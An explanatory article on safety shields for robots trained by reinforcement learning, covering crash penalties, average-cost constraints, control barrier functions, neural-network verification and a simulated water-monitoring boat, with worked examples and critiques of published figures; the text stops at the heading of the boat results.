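# Shields for robots trained by reinforcement learning: why they are needed, and whether they prevent collisions without costing success

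## Why learned controllers collide, and what a shield does

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Roboticists use it where the surroundings are hard to capture in equations, such as open water or a cluttered room. A controller can score highly and steer a robot to its target in nearly every test, yet still drive it into a rock in a situation that nobody tried. A shield, which many papers call a safety filter or runtime assurance, is a separate component that checks each action while the robot runs and replaces the unsafe ones. Shields can eliminate collisions, but they can also leave a robot stuck short of its target, so a fair test has to measure both collisions and success.

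### How a robot learns to reach a target

One example is a small boat that samples water quality. *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2021) presents a simulator for the boats of INTCATCH, an EU-funded project. The boat has two propellers and a top speed of 3 m/s. Ten times a second, its controller receives fifteen laser measurements of the distance to obstacles across the half-circle ahead, along with the direction and distance of the target. These 17 numbers describe the *state*, or as much of it as the boat can sense. The controller then outputs an *action*, which is a power setting for the two motors. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the boat senses into an action, and here it is a small neural network.

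After every action the simulator returns a *reward*. Marchesini and colleagues set it to the distance gained towards the target since the previous step, with +1 on arrival and −1 for a crash. Arrival or a crash ends the *episode*, which is one attempt at the task. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected value of the total

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. After 1,200 to 1,500 rounds of training, their best policies reached the target in about 95% of episodes.

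Nearly all of this learning takes place in simulation, because a policy needs a huge number of attempts and the early ones are close to random. Corsi, Farinelli and Camponogara (2024), in *Aquatic Navigation*, point out that collecting this experience on a real robot is slow and, with people or expensive hardware around, dangerous. But water is hard to simulate. Corsi and colleagues steered a simulated underwater vehicle along an ideal path with no currents, then gave a second vehicle the same commands with the currents on. The second vehicle hit the cave walls three times. A trained policy, unlike a fixed list of commands, can sense the drift and correct for it, but a policy trained only in simulated currents may encounter quite different ones in a river.

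### Why a crash penalty leaves some crashes

The obvious remedy is to punish crashes harder. To see how far that goes, suppose a boat can reach its target either through a gap between two rocks or by a detour that takes 100 more decisions, which is ten seconds. Ignore the reward for progress and count only +1 for arrival and −P for a crash. With γ = 0.999, the delay shrinks the value of arriving by the detour to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905 of its value through the gap. If the gap ends in a crash with probability p, it is worth (1 − p) − pP. The gap therefore scores higher whenever

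p < 0.095 / (1 + P).

With a penalty of 1, the best-scoring policy takes the gap as long as it crashes there less than about once in 21 attempts. A penalty of 100 lowers that threshold to about once in 1,060. No finite penalty lowers it to zero, because the best-scoring policy is the one with the highest average score, and a rare crash barely lowers the average.

A very large penalty causes a different problem, because the robot can avoid crashing by staying still. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) shows this with an agent on a toy island surrounded by water. The agent, which learned from rewards alone, soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two squares, avoiding the water but never reaching the goal.

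The argument so far concerns the best-scoring policy, but training only finds an approximation to it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive round a block, penalising and restarting it after every crash into a wall. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. Corsi and colleagues changed their reward to penalise closeness to the cave walls. The vehicle then hit the rocks less often and kept farther away from them, but some unsafe behaviour remained. A good success rate doesn't identify the safe policies either. Marchesini and colleagues found that equally successful networks differed widely in how often they could choose to turn towards a nearby obstacle.

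### Why a limit on average cost leaves some too

Constrained reinforcement learning counts crashes in a cost that is separate from the reward. Each unsafe event adds to this cost, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a set limit. A common method puts a weight on the cost and raises that weight as long as the average cost exceeds the limit.

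The limit still applies to an average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. A policy runs 100 episodes, of which 90 have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The mean cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit.

They then measured how bad the worst episodes are in practice. They took five standard algorithms and three simulated navigation tasks, ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, and averaged the ten most costly. That average came to between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Many of these policies had not even met the limit on the mean. On the one task where all five algorithms ran, the three that performed best had mean costs of 47 to 52 against the budget of 25. The only algorithm with a mean inside the budget, at 19, still averaged 139 in its worst tenth, and it had almost stopped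 doing the task: its reward was 2.9, where the best reached about 25. (The cost counts violations step by step, so one long stay in a hazard zone can produce a large figure. These are not 139 separate crashes.)

Tightening the constraint did not help in navigation among dense hazards. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods, some of which aimed directly at the worst episodes, and the reward fell towards zero before the worst tenth of episodes came near the budget. Results were better for simulated running robots under a speed limit, where several methods brought the worst episodes within budget without losing reward. The difference seems to depend on whether safe, successful episodes are common enough to learn from. The navigation result is the relevant one for a boat among rocks.

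In theory, a budget of zero forbids every collision, since costs cannot be negative and a single crash would lift the average above zero. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) trained policies with that threshold in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, and collisions still occurred after learning had levelled off. Training can only estimate the average from the episodes it has run. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 1,000 will contain no crash about nine times out of ten, and the learner will have nothing to correct. Newer methods, such as the one in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), apply the constraint to every state instead of to the average. That is a better target, but a network still has to learn to meet it, and a training method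 does not by itself check the finished policy's actions on the water.

A single collision can destroy a monitoring boat. If the hull splits on a rock, water reaches the batteries and electronics, and the boat sinks with its instruments. Corsi and colleagues say safety matters so much on water because equipment is costly and rescue is difficult. Marzari and colleagues add the safety of people who work near such robots. At three metres per second, a jogger's pace, a boat is fast enough to hurt a swimmer.

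### What a shield is and where it sits

Bloem, Könighofer and others proposed shields for reactive systems, which respond continuously to inputs. Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues brought them into reinforcement learning. As originally defined, a shield must be correct, so that the robot and shield together never break the safety rule. It must also interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only when that action could lead to a violation.

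A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of safe actions. If the boat has seven motor settings and three of them would take it into the bank, the policy picks from the other four. A shield placed after the policy lets it choose freely and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one, which is called an *override*. This second kind has the practical advantage that it works on a policy that has already been trained, and the engineer does not need to understand the network inside. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert one kind into the other, with the list of safe actions made up of those that the later shield would leave unchanged.

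Neither form of shield represents the robot's goal. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, treats this as a strength, because engineers can leave the goal out of the shield's model and keep the model small. It also means that nothing in the shield directs the boat to its target. A boat that cuts its engines in still water satisfies what control theorists call *safety*, which means that bad things never happen, but not *liveness*, which means that good things eventually do.

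### Three ways to build a shield

**Synthesis from a logical rule.** Alshiekh and colleagues write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "in the next step", and use an algorithm to compute the shield. In one of their examples, a 100-litre hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inlet valve must keep its setting for three seconds after it is switched. The engineer also supplies a coarse model of the surroundings, in which an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out.

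The algorithm treats this as a game against the worst possible surroundings. It first marks every state that breaks the rule. Then it repeatedly marks every state from which the surroundings could force a violation whatever the controller does, until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the *safe set*, from which the system can stay out of danger forever if it acts correctly. For the tank, the resulting shield prevents the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres doesn't break the rule, but the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, in which six more litres could come in and fill the tank. The same lookahead makes a car brake long before a cliff edge.

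A shield of this kind needs a model with a finite number of states that covers everything the surroundings might do. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the robot enter it, and the guarantee fails. Planning for the worst case can also rule out nearly every action, so some shields accept a small risk instead. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps let the drone pass between two buildings. A shield that allowed no risk sent it the long way round, which lowered its final reward.

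Allowing some risk also creates a theoretical problem. Heck and colleagues proved that, in general, no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and avoid interfering with every policy that already meets it. For example, suppose a robot ends up in one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room offers a safe action and one that always causes a crash. The limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. A policy that chooses the crashing action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both crashes every time. If the robot chooses the crashing action in the first room, the shield can't distinguish between these policies, because the robot never reaches the second room. The shield must therefore either block some acceptable policies or allow an unacceptable one.

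**Control barrier functions.** Many robots have speeds and motor powers that vary continuously, which suits a method from control theory better than a list of states. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set it out as follows. The engineer writes down a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The shield allows only those actions for which

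dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. As long as some available action always meets this condition, a robot that starts in the safe set stays in it. When the policy's action breaks the condition, the shield computes the closest action that meets it. On a boat, as *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) illustrates, the condition rules out certain combinations of rudder and thrust, and the shield moves the command to the nearest combination that remains.

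This shield needs the positions of the obstacles, a model of how each command changes the robot's motion, and the limits of the motors. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where no action satisfies both the safety condition and the motor limits.

A **predictive safety filter** plans a short safe trajectory at every step and changes the policy's action only as much as needed to follow that trajectory. It is a form of model predictive control, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) lists with barrier functions among the main kinds of safety filter. The planner needs a motion model that is accurate several seconds ahead, the limits of the motors and rudder, and an estimate of where other traffic will be by then.

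### A robot and a wall

The barrier condition is easy to try out by hand. A robot drives straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, its speed is v, and it must stay at least 1 m away, so h = d − 1. The distance shrinks at the rate v, which means dh/dt = −v. With the simplest choice of α, a constant times h, the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 1).

With α = 0.5 per second, the limit at d = 3 m is 0.5 × 2 = 1 m/s. If the policy commands 2 m/s, the shield cuts it to 1 m/s. The limit falls to 0.5 m/s at 2 m from the wall and 0.1 m/s at 1.2 m, so the robot slows as it approaches the 1 m line and never crosses it.

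If the goal is 0.5 m from the wall, the unshielded robot could reach it, but the shielded robot never will. It stays near the 1 m line until time runs out, so the episode fails even though the shield worked as designed.

The shielded robot can reach a goal 1.1 m from the wall, but slowly. Starting 3 m from the wall, it needs about 6 seconds, while an unshielded robot moving at 2 m/s needs just under 1. Raising α to 2 cuts the shielded robot's time to about 1.7 seconds because the shield intervenes later. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes an equivalent setting in its own filter, which ranges from a permissive check to early, gentle intervention.

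A robot needs strong brakes if its shield intervenes late. With α = 2 and a speed of 2 m/s, the shield starts limiting speed 2 m from the wall and requires a deceleration of 4 m/s². If the robot can manage only 1 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop and ends up touching the wall. With α = 0.5, the same robot can brake just hard enough. The mistake is to treat speed as something the robot can set at will. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 introduction, explains that the simple barrier rule works only if the command acts directly on the rate of change of h. By that criterion, a robot that commands acceleration needs a different treatment. One option is to subtract the stopping distance, which gives h = d − 1 − v²/2 for brakes of 1 m/s². At 3 m and 2 m/s this h is zero, so the robot is at the last point where full braking can keep it 1 m from the wall.

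A current that the model leaves out can also push the robot inside the 1 m line. If the current runs towards the wall at 0.3 m/s, with α back at 0.5, the rule requires reverse thrust once the robot crosses the line, but that thrust balances the current only at d = 0.4 m. Ames and colleagues describe this pull back towards the safe set as a practical merit of the method. Here it keeps the robot off the wall but not the promised metre away, and a boat that cannot reverse would drift into the wall.

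A robot can also get stuck when its goal lies well clear of any obstacle. Suppose a boat heads straight for a target on the far side of a long jetty. The shield substitutes the closest safe action, which removes the motion into the jetty and keeps the sideways part. The boat then moves along the jetty until it is directly opposite its target, where it stops. Control theorists call such a spot an undesired equilibrium, and *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines when barrier filters produce them. A policy that has learned to go round jetties may avoid getting stuck.

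### Counting what becomes of each episode

Every episode ends in one of three ways: the robot reaches its goal, collides, or does neither before the time limit, which is a *timeout*. A collision rate of zero therefore doesn't show how many of the former collisions became successes and how many became timeouts. The invented figures below compare three shields on the same base policy, which is the trained policy without a shield.

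| | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| With shield A | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| With shield B | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| With shield C | 65% | 0% | 35% |

All three shields eliminate collisions, but they affect the success rate differently. The change in the success rate equals the collisions removed minus the timeouts added. Shield A raises it by 17 points, B leaves it unchanged, and C lowers it by 15. Whether C is still worth having depends on how much a crash costs compared with retrieving a stranded boat.

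These totals don't show how individual episodes changed. Under shield B, all 18 points of collisions may have turned into timeouts. But the totals would be the same if 10 of those points turned into successes and the other 8 into timeouts, while 10 points of episodes that used to succeed now timed out. In that case, the shield would be interfering with the policy in episodes where it already succeeded. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases only by running the policy with and without the shield from the same starting positions and comparing the outcomes episode by episode.

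Time to goal and path length measure how much a shield delays the robot and lengthens its route in episodes that still succeed. Whether a delayed episode counts as a success depends on the time limit. The robot that needs 6 seconds to reach a goal 1.1 m from the wall succeeds under a ten-second limit but times out under a five-second one. Papers often average these measures over successful episodes only, which can make the shielded robot look faster than it is. If the shield causes the hard episodes to time out, only the short, easy trips remain in the average. A more reliable comparison uses only the episodes that the robot completes both with and without the shield.

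## Navigation policies with no collisions in testing that failed verification

A collision count covers only the situations that came up in the test episodes. Formal verification checks mathematically whether a network meets a stated property for every input in a region, including inputs that no test produced. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applied it to policies that had done well in testing on two simulated navigation tasks, Particle World and mapless navigation. In mapless navigation, a robot has to reach a target using its sensors and no map. The researchers trained more than 250 agents for each task and analysed the five best. In Particle World, these five reached the target in 91% to 97% of episodes and had no collisions in 100 random trials, but for each one a verifier found an input at which the policy chose a forbidden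 action.

A policy can have no collisions in testing and still fail verification. A hundred trials without a collision do not rule out a fairly high collision rate, and a forbidden action at one input does not always cause a crash.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a policy collides with probability p in each episode, independently of the others. The chance of n episodes without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

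(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 trials without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is 2.95%, or about one collision in 34 episodes. After 10 such trials, the approximation 3/n gives 30% and the exact formula gives 25.9%. Showing with the same confidence that a policy crashes less than once in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes without a collision. If each episode lasts five minutes, a real boat would need to run for 104 days without a pause. A simulator can run that many episodes overnight, but the bound then holds only for the mix of situations that the simulator generates.

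The bound also assumes that nobody used the trials to choose the policy. If 250 agents all collide in 3% of episodes, each has a 4.8% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision. About 12 will do so, and an engineer who picks the best five will see no collisions in their trials. Running new trials after the selection avoids this problem.

Corsi and colleagues also report collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% for the same five Particle World policies without a shield. The paper doesn't state whether these are percentages of episodes or of single steps, or how many runs they come from. If they refer to episodes, they are consistent with the collision-free trials. A policy that collides in 0.21% of episodes has an 81% chance of completing 100 without a collision, and one that collides in 0.62% has a 54% chance. If they refer to steps, the two results are very hard to reconcile, because with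 50 steps to an episode, even 0.21% per step would mean a collision in about one episode in ten. The paper also gives success rates such as 95.6%, which cannot come from 100 trials alone. The most likely explanation is that the figures come from a longer test in which a few collisions occurred.

### The question a verifier answers

The engineer gives the verifier a region of inputs and a description of the forbidden outputs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini use the example of a robot that can go forward, left or right in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). The region contains all laser readings that show an obstacle directly ahead, allowing for some sensor noise, and the forbidden outputs are those in which "forward" gets the highest score. The verifier must determine whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. It returns such an input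 as a counterexample if one exists, and otherwise the result is a proof that covers infinitely many inputs.

Verification is difficult because of the network's units. A common type, the ReLU, is active when its input is positive and passes that input on. Otherwise it outputs zero. Once the verifier has fixed which units are active, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer solves easily. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The policies that Corsi and colleagues verified are tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons each, yet 32 ReLUs allow up to about 4.3 billion combinations, and 64 allow up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

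Verifiers avoid trying most combinations of active and inactive units. *Reluplex*, an early algorithm, first ignores the ReLU rules and solves only the linear part, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains. The resulting bounds often show that a unit is always active or always inactive within the region, so Reluplex has to split into cases only for the remaining units.

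No such trick is likely to work quickly on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. No known method solves every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

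*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems in which each variable of a puzzle becomes a network input between 0 and 1. Half the network checks the puzzle's conditions, and the other half flags any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. The network can produce the target output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

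*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the reachability problem is hard even for a network with a single layer. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), fills a gap in an earlier proof by bounding how many digits a counterexample may need.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical verification problems are much easier. For the harder ones, an engineer can use an incomplete verifier. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that such a verifier replaces the exact problem with a looser one that it can solve quickly. As a result, it sometimes fails to prove a property that is true.

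### Would the robot ever meet the unsafe input?

A policy that fails verification may never collide in practice. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, the verifier considered every combination of sensor readings and positions in the region, and some of these may be physically impossible. A laser scan whose neighbouring beams alternate between ten centimetres and ten metres would need a row of thin poles. The policy also influences which inputs it receives, so one that turns away from walls early may never enter the corner where it would choose wrongly. A boat that decides ten times a second can also often correct one bad action with the next. A counterexample is therefore not an estimate of the collision rate, and a policy with a single unreachable counterexample might run for years without trouble.

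The problem with this objection is that engineers usually rely on tests to judge what a policy will "never meet". *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) points out that conclusions from simulation depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions cover real operation. A strong current or a failed sensor can put a robot in states that the policy would have avoided in calm water. The collision figures of 0.21% to 0.62% also show that these policies sometimes cause collisions, although the figures don't link those collisions to the inputs that the verifier found.

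A policy can also pass this kind of verification and still crash, because the check covers only one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues warn in their survey that small errors can build up over many steps. Ruling out such crashes requires a model of how the robot moves and a much larger calculation.

A proof of safety is strong evidence about the property it covers, but an engineer can tell little about risk from a single counterexample without knowing how large the unsafe regions are and where they lie.

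### From a verdict to a map

If a yes-or-no verifier finds a counterexample for each of five policies, an engineer can't use the results to choose between them. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, point out that one network may fail only in a small patch around its counterexample, while another fails across much of the region. The verifier also doesn't supply a better action to take. The engineer could retrain the policy, and Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made retraining more effective by penalising a policy for its estimated violations. Their robots entered fewer unsafe states, but still entered some.

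An exact map of the safe regions is harder to compute than a yes-or-no answer about safety. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, where even finding one is hard. For a small network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, an exact count took 234 minutes and showed that 79.1% of the region was safe. The 2023 paper's approximate method, ε-ProVe, estimated 78.5% in 0.4 seconds.

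ε-ProVe starts with the whole region as one box, draws random inputs from it and runs the network on each. If every sample is safe, it labels the box safe. If every sample is unsafe, it labels the box unsafe. If the samples are mixed, it cuts the box in half and repeats the procedure on each half. It stops when the boxes reach a minimum size, set by ε, and does not count any that are still mixed as safe.

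The guarantee uses the same arithmetic as the clean test record. If all n samples from a box are safe, then at least a fraction R of the box is safe, with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. Marzari and colleagues used n = 3,500 and R = 99.5%. The chance of being wrong about any one box is then about 1 in 40 million, so the guarantee can hold for 10,000 boxes at once with more than 99.9% confidence. But up to 0.5% of each "safe" box may still be unsafe, so the label doesn't prove that the whole box is safe.

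Corsi and colleagues built their shielding method around such a map:

1. They split the input space into boxes and use sampling to estimate which ones are safe.
2. They pass the apparently safe boxes to Marabou, a formal verifier, which tries to prove that each contains no unsafe input.
3. They cluster everything that remains into a smaller number of regions with a compact description, so that the robot can quickly tell whether its current input lies in one of them.
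4. While the robot runs, the shield checks the policy's action only in those regions. Elsewhere the policy acts alone.

If this map marks a safe box as unsafe, the shield runs unnecessarily and wastes some time. The more serious error is marking an unsafe box as safe, because the shield is then off and a forbidden action can get through. The Marabou step prevents this error. Corsi and colleagues skipped that step for mapless navigation, so there the decision to leave the shield off is based on samples. Even with the proofs, the guarantee depends on the shield having a safe action to offer in the remaining regions, a condition called realizability.

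### What the shield costs at run time

Verification took about two hours per policy. An engineer runs it once before the robot sets off, and again after any retraining. The shield adds computing time to the decisions it checks. The table shows running time with a shield as a multiple of the time without one.

| | Particle World | Mapless navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Shield checks every decision | 31–40 times | about 4.5 times |
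| Shield checks only the remaining regions | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Formal proof of the safe regions | yes | no |

In Particle World, the method removed roughly half the overhead, but the shielded policy was still more than ten times slower than the unshielded one. Corsi and colleagues measured this with 1,000 formulas encoded in the shield, so a shield with only a few simple rules would probably add less overhead.

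Whether a 13-fold or 40-fold slowdown matters depends on the time in milliseconds, which the paper does not give. The water-monitoring boat described earlier decides ten times a second, so it has 100 milliseconds per decision. If the unshielded computation took 1 millisecond, even a 40-fold slowdown would fit. If it took 5 milliseconds, the full shield would need up to 200 and miss the deadline, while the selective shield would need 65 to 110 and meet it for only some policies. The ratios also look worse because the networks are very small and take little time to run. With a large network, the same shield would add the same number of milliseconds, but the slowdown would be a smaller multiple.

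The mapless figures also roughly indicate how often the shield ran. If looking up the region takes no time, and each checked decision takes 4.5 times as long as an unchecked one, an average of 1.5 means the shield ran on about one decision in seven, and an average of 3.6 means it ran on about three in four. Some of these policies therefore seem to have spent much of their time in regions that the method could not prove safe. Most inputs in such a region may be harmless, but the robot was not staying far from the doubtful ones, which bears on the objection that robots never meet the unsafe inputs.

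### What size of network a verifier can handle now

Verifiers have become much faster since *Reluplex*. One of its test cases was ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that at the 2026 competition, three tools completed all 186 checks on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. A single check on a policy with 32 or 64 neurons should now be routine, although a full map needs a great many checks.

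The table gives the best result by any single tool on some of the competition's other problems. A case counts as solved if the tool proved the property or found a valid counterexample.

| What the tools checked | Inputs | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor's controller | 6 | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
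| Aircraft turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Camera-based controller for a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Image classifiers, near single images | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

The controllers in this table have at most six inputs. The water-monitoring boat's controller has 17, and the mapless navigation networks that Marzari and colleagues tried ε-ProVe on have 22. For one of those networks, even the sampling method took a minute instead of a fraction of a second. The image classifiers have far more inputs, but the tools only had to consider small changes to one picture at a time, which is a much smaller region than the set of all scans a boat might receive.

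The taxiing controller steers by camera and has 203,000 parameters, but its camera images come from a second network with only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof therefore covers only the images that this second network can generate, and a real runway in rain may not look like any of them.

The safety certificates are the most relevant to robots that must stay safe over many steps. Each of those 12 problems combines the controller, a model of the system's motion and a function meant to mark out a safe set. The tools had to check whether the function does this over the whole bounded state space. The best ones proved six cases and refuted the other six. This goes well beyond checking one action at a time, but it has so far been done only for systems whose state can be described with a handful of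 numbers.

Verifiers have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, had none. The organisers would eventually like every tool to output a proof that other software can check.

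Existing verification methods still mostly cannot handle policies with a memory. Such a policy chooses its next action based on past inputs as well as the current one, so a verifier has to consider every internal state that a real history could produce. Marzari and colleagues explain that existing methods cannot easily tell those states from impossible ones, so the methods may report counterexamples that could never occur or fail to prove that a safe policy is safe.

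## A simulated water-monitoring boat and an indoor robot

In verification-guided shielding, a map of a policy's unsafe regions determines when the shield runs. In 2025, Marzari and colleagues used the same kind of map to build a shield based on a control barrier function. They tested it on a simulated water-monitoring boat and on an indoor robot, first in simulation and then in the real world. No shielded robot collided in any reported test, and success rates rose or stayed at 100%. But the reasons for the increases differ between policies, and some of the published figures are inconsistent with the number of runs.

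### Why monitor water with an autonomous boat

People traditionally monitor lakes and rivers by taking measurements in person. *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) describes this as costly, slow and often too infrequent to catch changes in time. For example, a discharge of pollution that lasts an afternoon can go unnoticed between two visits. A self-steering boat could stay out longer and return to a suspicious spot immediately.

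*Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (Bianchi, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes the real boat on which the Verona simulator is based. The boat measures acidity, dissolved oxygen, conductivity and temperature, and operators can add heavy-metal sensors or a water sampler. It finds its position with GPS, a compass, an accelerometer and a gyroscope, and carries a sonar and a stereo camera for avoiding collisions. The group wants an untrained person to be able to release it into a reservoir and leave it to work with very little supervision.

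That aim is the main argument for a shield. Wind, waves and reflected light disturb the boat or its sensors, and obstacles move above and below the surface. A supervisor on the bank, who may know nothing about neural networks, cannot catch a bad decision within a tenth of a second.

### From recorded collisions to a corrected command

In 2021, Marchesini and colleagues had already proposed a run-time check for this boat, which would store a list of the input regions where the policy breaks a safety rule and search it before every action. The search always took less than 0.09 seconds, just within the 0.1 seconds between decisions. They reported no collision results for this check, and it only detects bad actions, while the 2025 method also computes a good replacement.

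When the agent collides during training, Marzari and colleagues record the sensor readings and the action that led to the collision. They then define a box of similar readings around these, within which the policy must not choose that action. Marzari's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (2026), which tests the method further, gives an example in which the boat has driven forward into an obstacle. The readings run from 0 to 1, and the box extends each one downwards by 0.2, so a reading of 0.25 becomes the range from 0.05 to 0.25. The 0.2 is based on the boat's size, its top speed and an assumed maximum current.

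Within each box, the sampling method ε-ProVe finds the parts where the policy still chooses the forbidden action. The remaining parts of the boxes form the safe set. Because the boxes describe sensor readings instead of places on a map, Marzari and colleagues expect them to apply in waters the boat has never visited.

The barrier function itself uses positions. For a robot at p and a detected obstacle at p_obs, it is

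h = ‖p − p_obs‖² − d²,

which is positive as long as the robot is farther than the safe distance d from the obstacle. The printed rule for d is odd:

d = max(σ, ‖p − p_area‖²).

Here σ is a minimum based on the sensor's precision, and p_area is the centre of an unsafe area. Under this rule, the required clearance grows as the robot moves away from the unsafe area. A robot 3 m from the centre would have to stay 9 m from obstacles, but one 0.5 m from the centre would need only 0.25 m, or σ if that is larger. The rule also compares a length with a squared length.

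Marzari repeats the formula in the thesis, but the algorithm there takes d as a fixed input. The algorithm corrects the policy when the robot is closer than d to an unsafe area, or when a laser reading falls below σ. In the real-robot tests, d was 0.15 and σ was 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fixed distances make sense, so the software probably used them and the formula is probably a mistake.

The policy outputs a forward speed v and a turn rate ω. The shield adds a correction to each, and a small optimisation chooses the pair of corrections with the smallest sum of squares that meets the barrier condition. For the indoor robot with heading θ, the condition is

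2(p − p_obs)·(cos θ, sin θ) v + 2(p − p_obs)·(−sin θ, cos θ) ω + α(h) ≥ 0,

where v and ω already include the corrections.

Suppose an obstacle lies 0.4 m ahead of the robot and 0.2 m to its left, the safe distance is 0.4 m, and α(h) is simply h. Then h = 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, and the condition reduces to

0.8v + 0.4ω ≤ 0.04.

A policy that commands 0.2 m/s straight ahead breaks it, because 0.8 × 0.2 is 0.16. The smallest correction slows the robot to 0.08 m/s and turns it right, away from the obstacle, at 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) per second.

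When the obstacle is straight ahead at 0.4 m, both h and the turning term are zero, so the condition becomes v ≤ 0. The shield stops the robot but doesn't turn it. Unless the policy turns the robot, it stays there until the episode times out.

Strictly, the turning rate ω should not appear in the condition, because turning on the spot doesn't change the distance from the robot's centre to an obstacle. The turning term would be correct for a point one unit of length in front of the robot, which swings sideways when the robot turns. Engineers often place the barrier on such a point, because otherwise the optimisation can only make the robot brake.

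On the boat, the corrected speed and turn rate go to a low-level controller, which computes the thrust of the left and right propellers. It predicts the boat's motion over a short horizon, including drag and buoyancy, and picks the thrusts that best follow the commanded speeds within the motors' limits. The controller does not use the barrier condition, which assumes that speed changes immediately. Marzari and colleagues plot a short run in which the simulated boat follows its commands closely. In a strong current, the boat might not follow them closely, and a correct command from the shield would then not be enough to prevent a collision.

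### Results for the simulated boat

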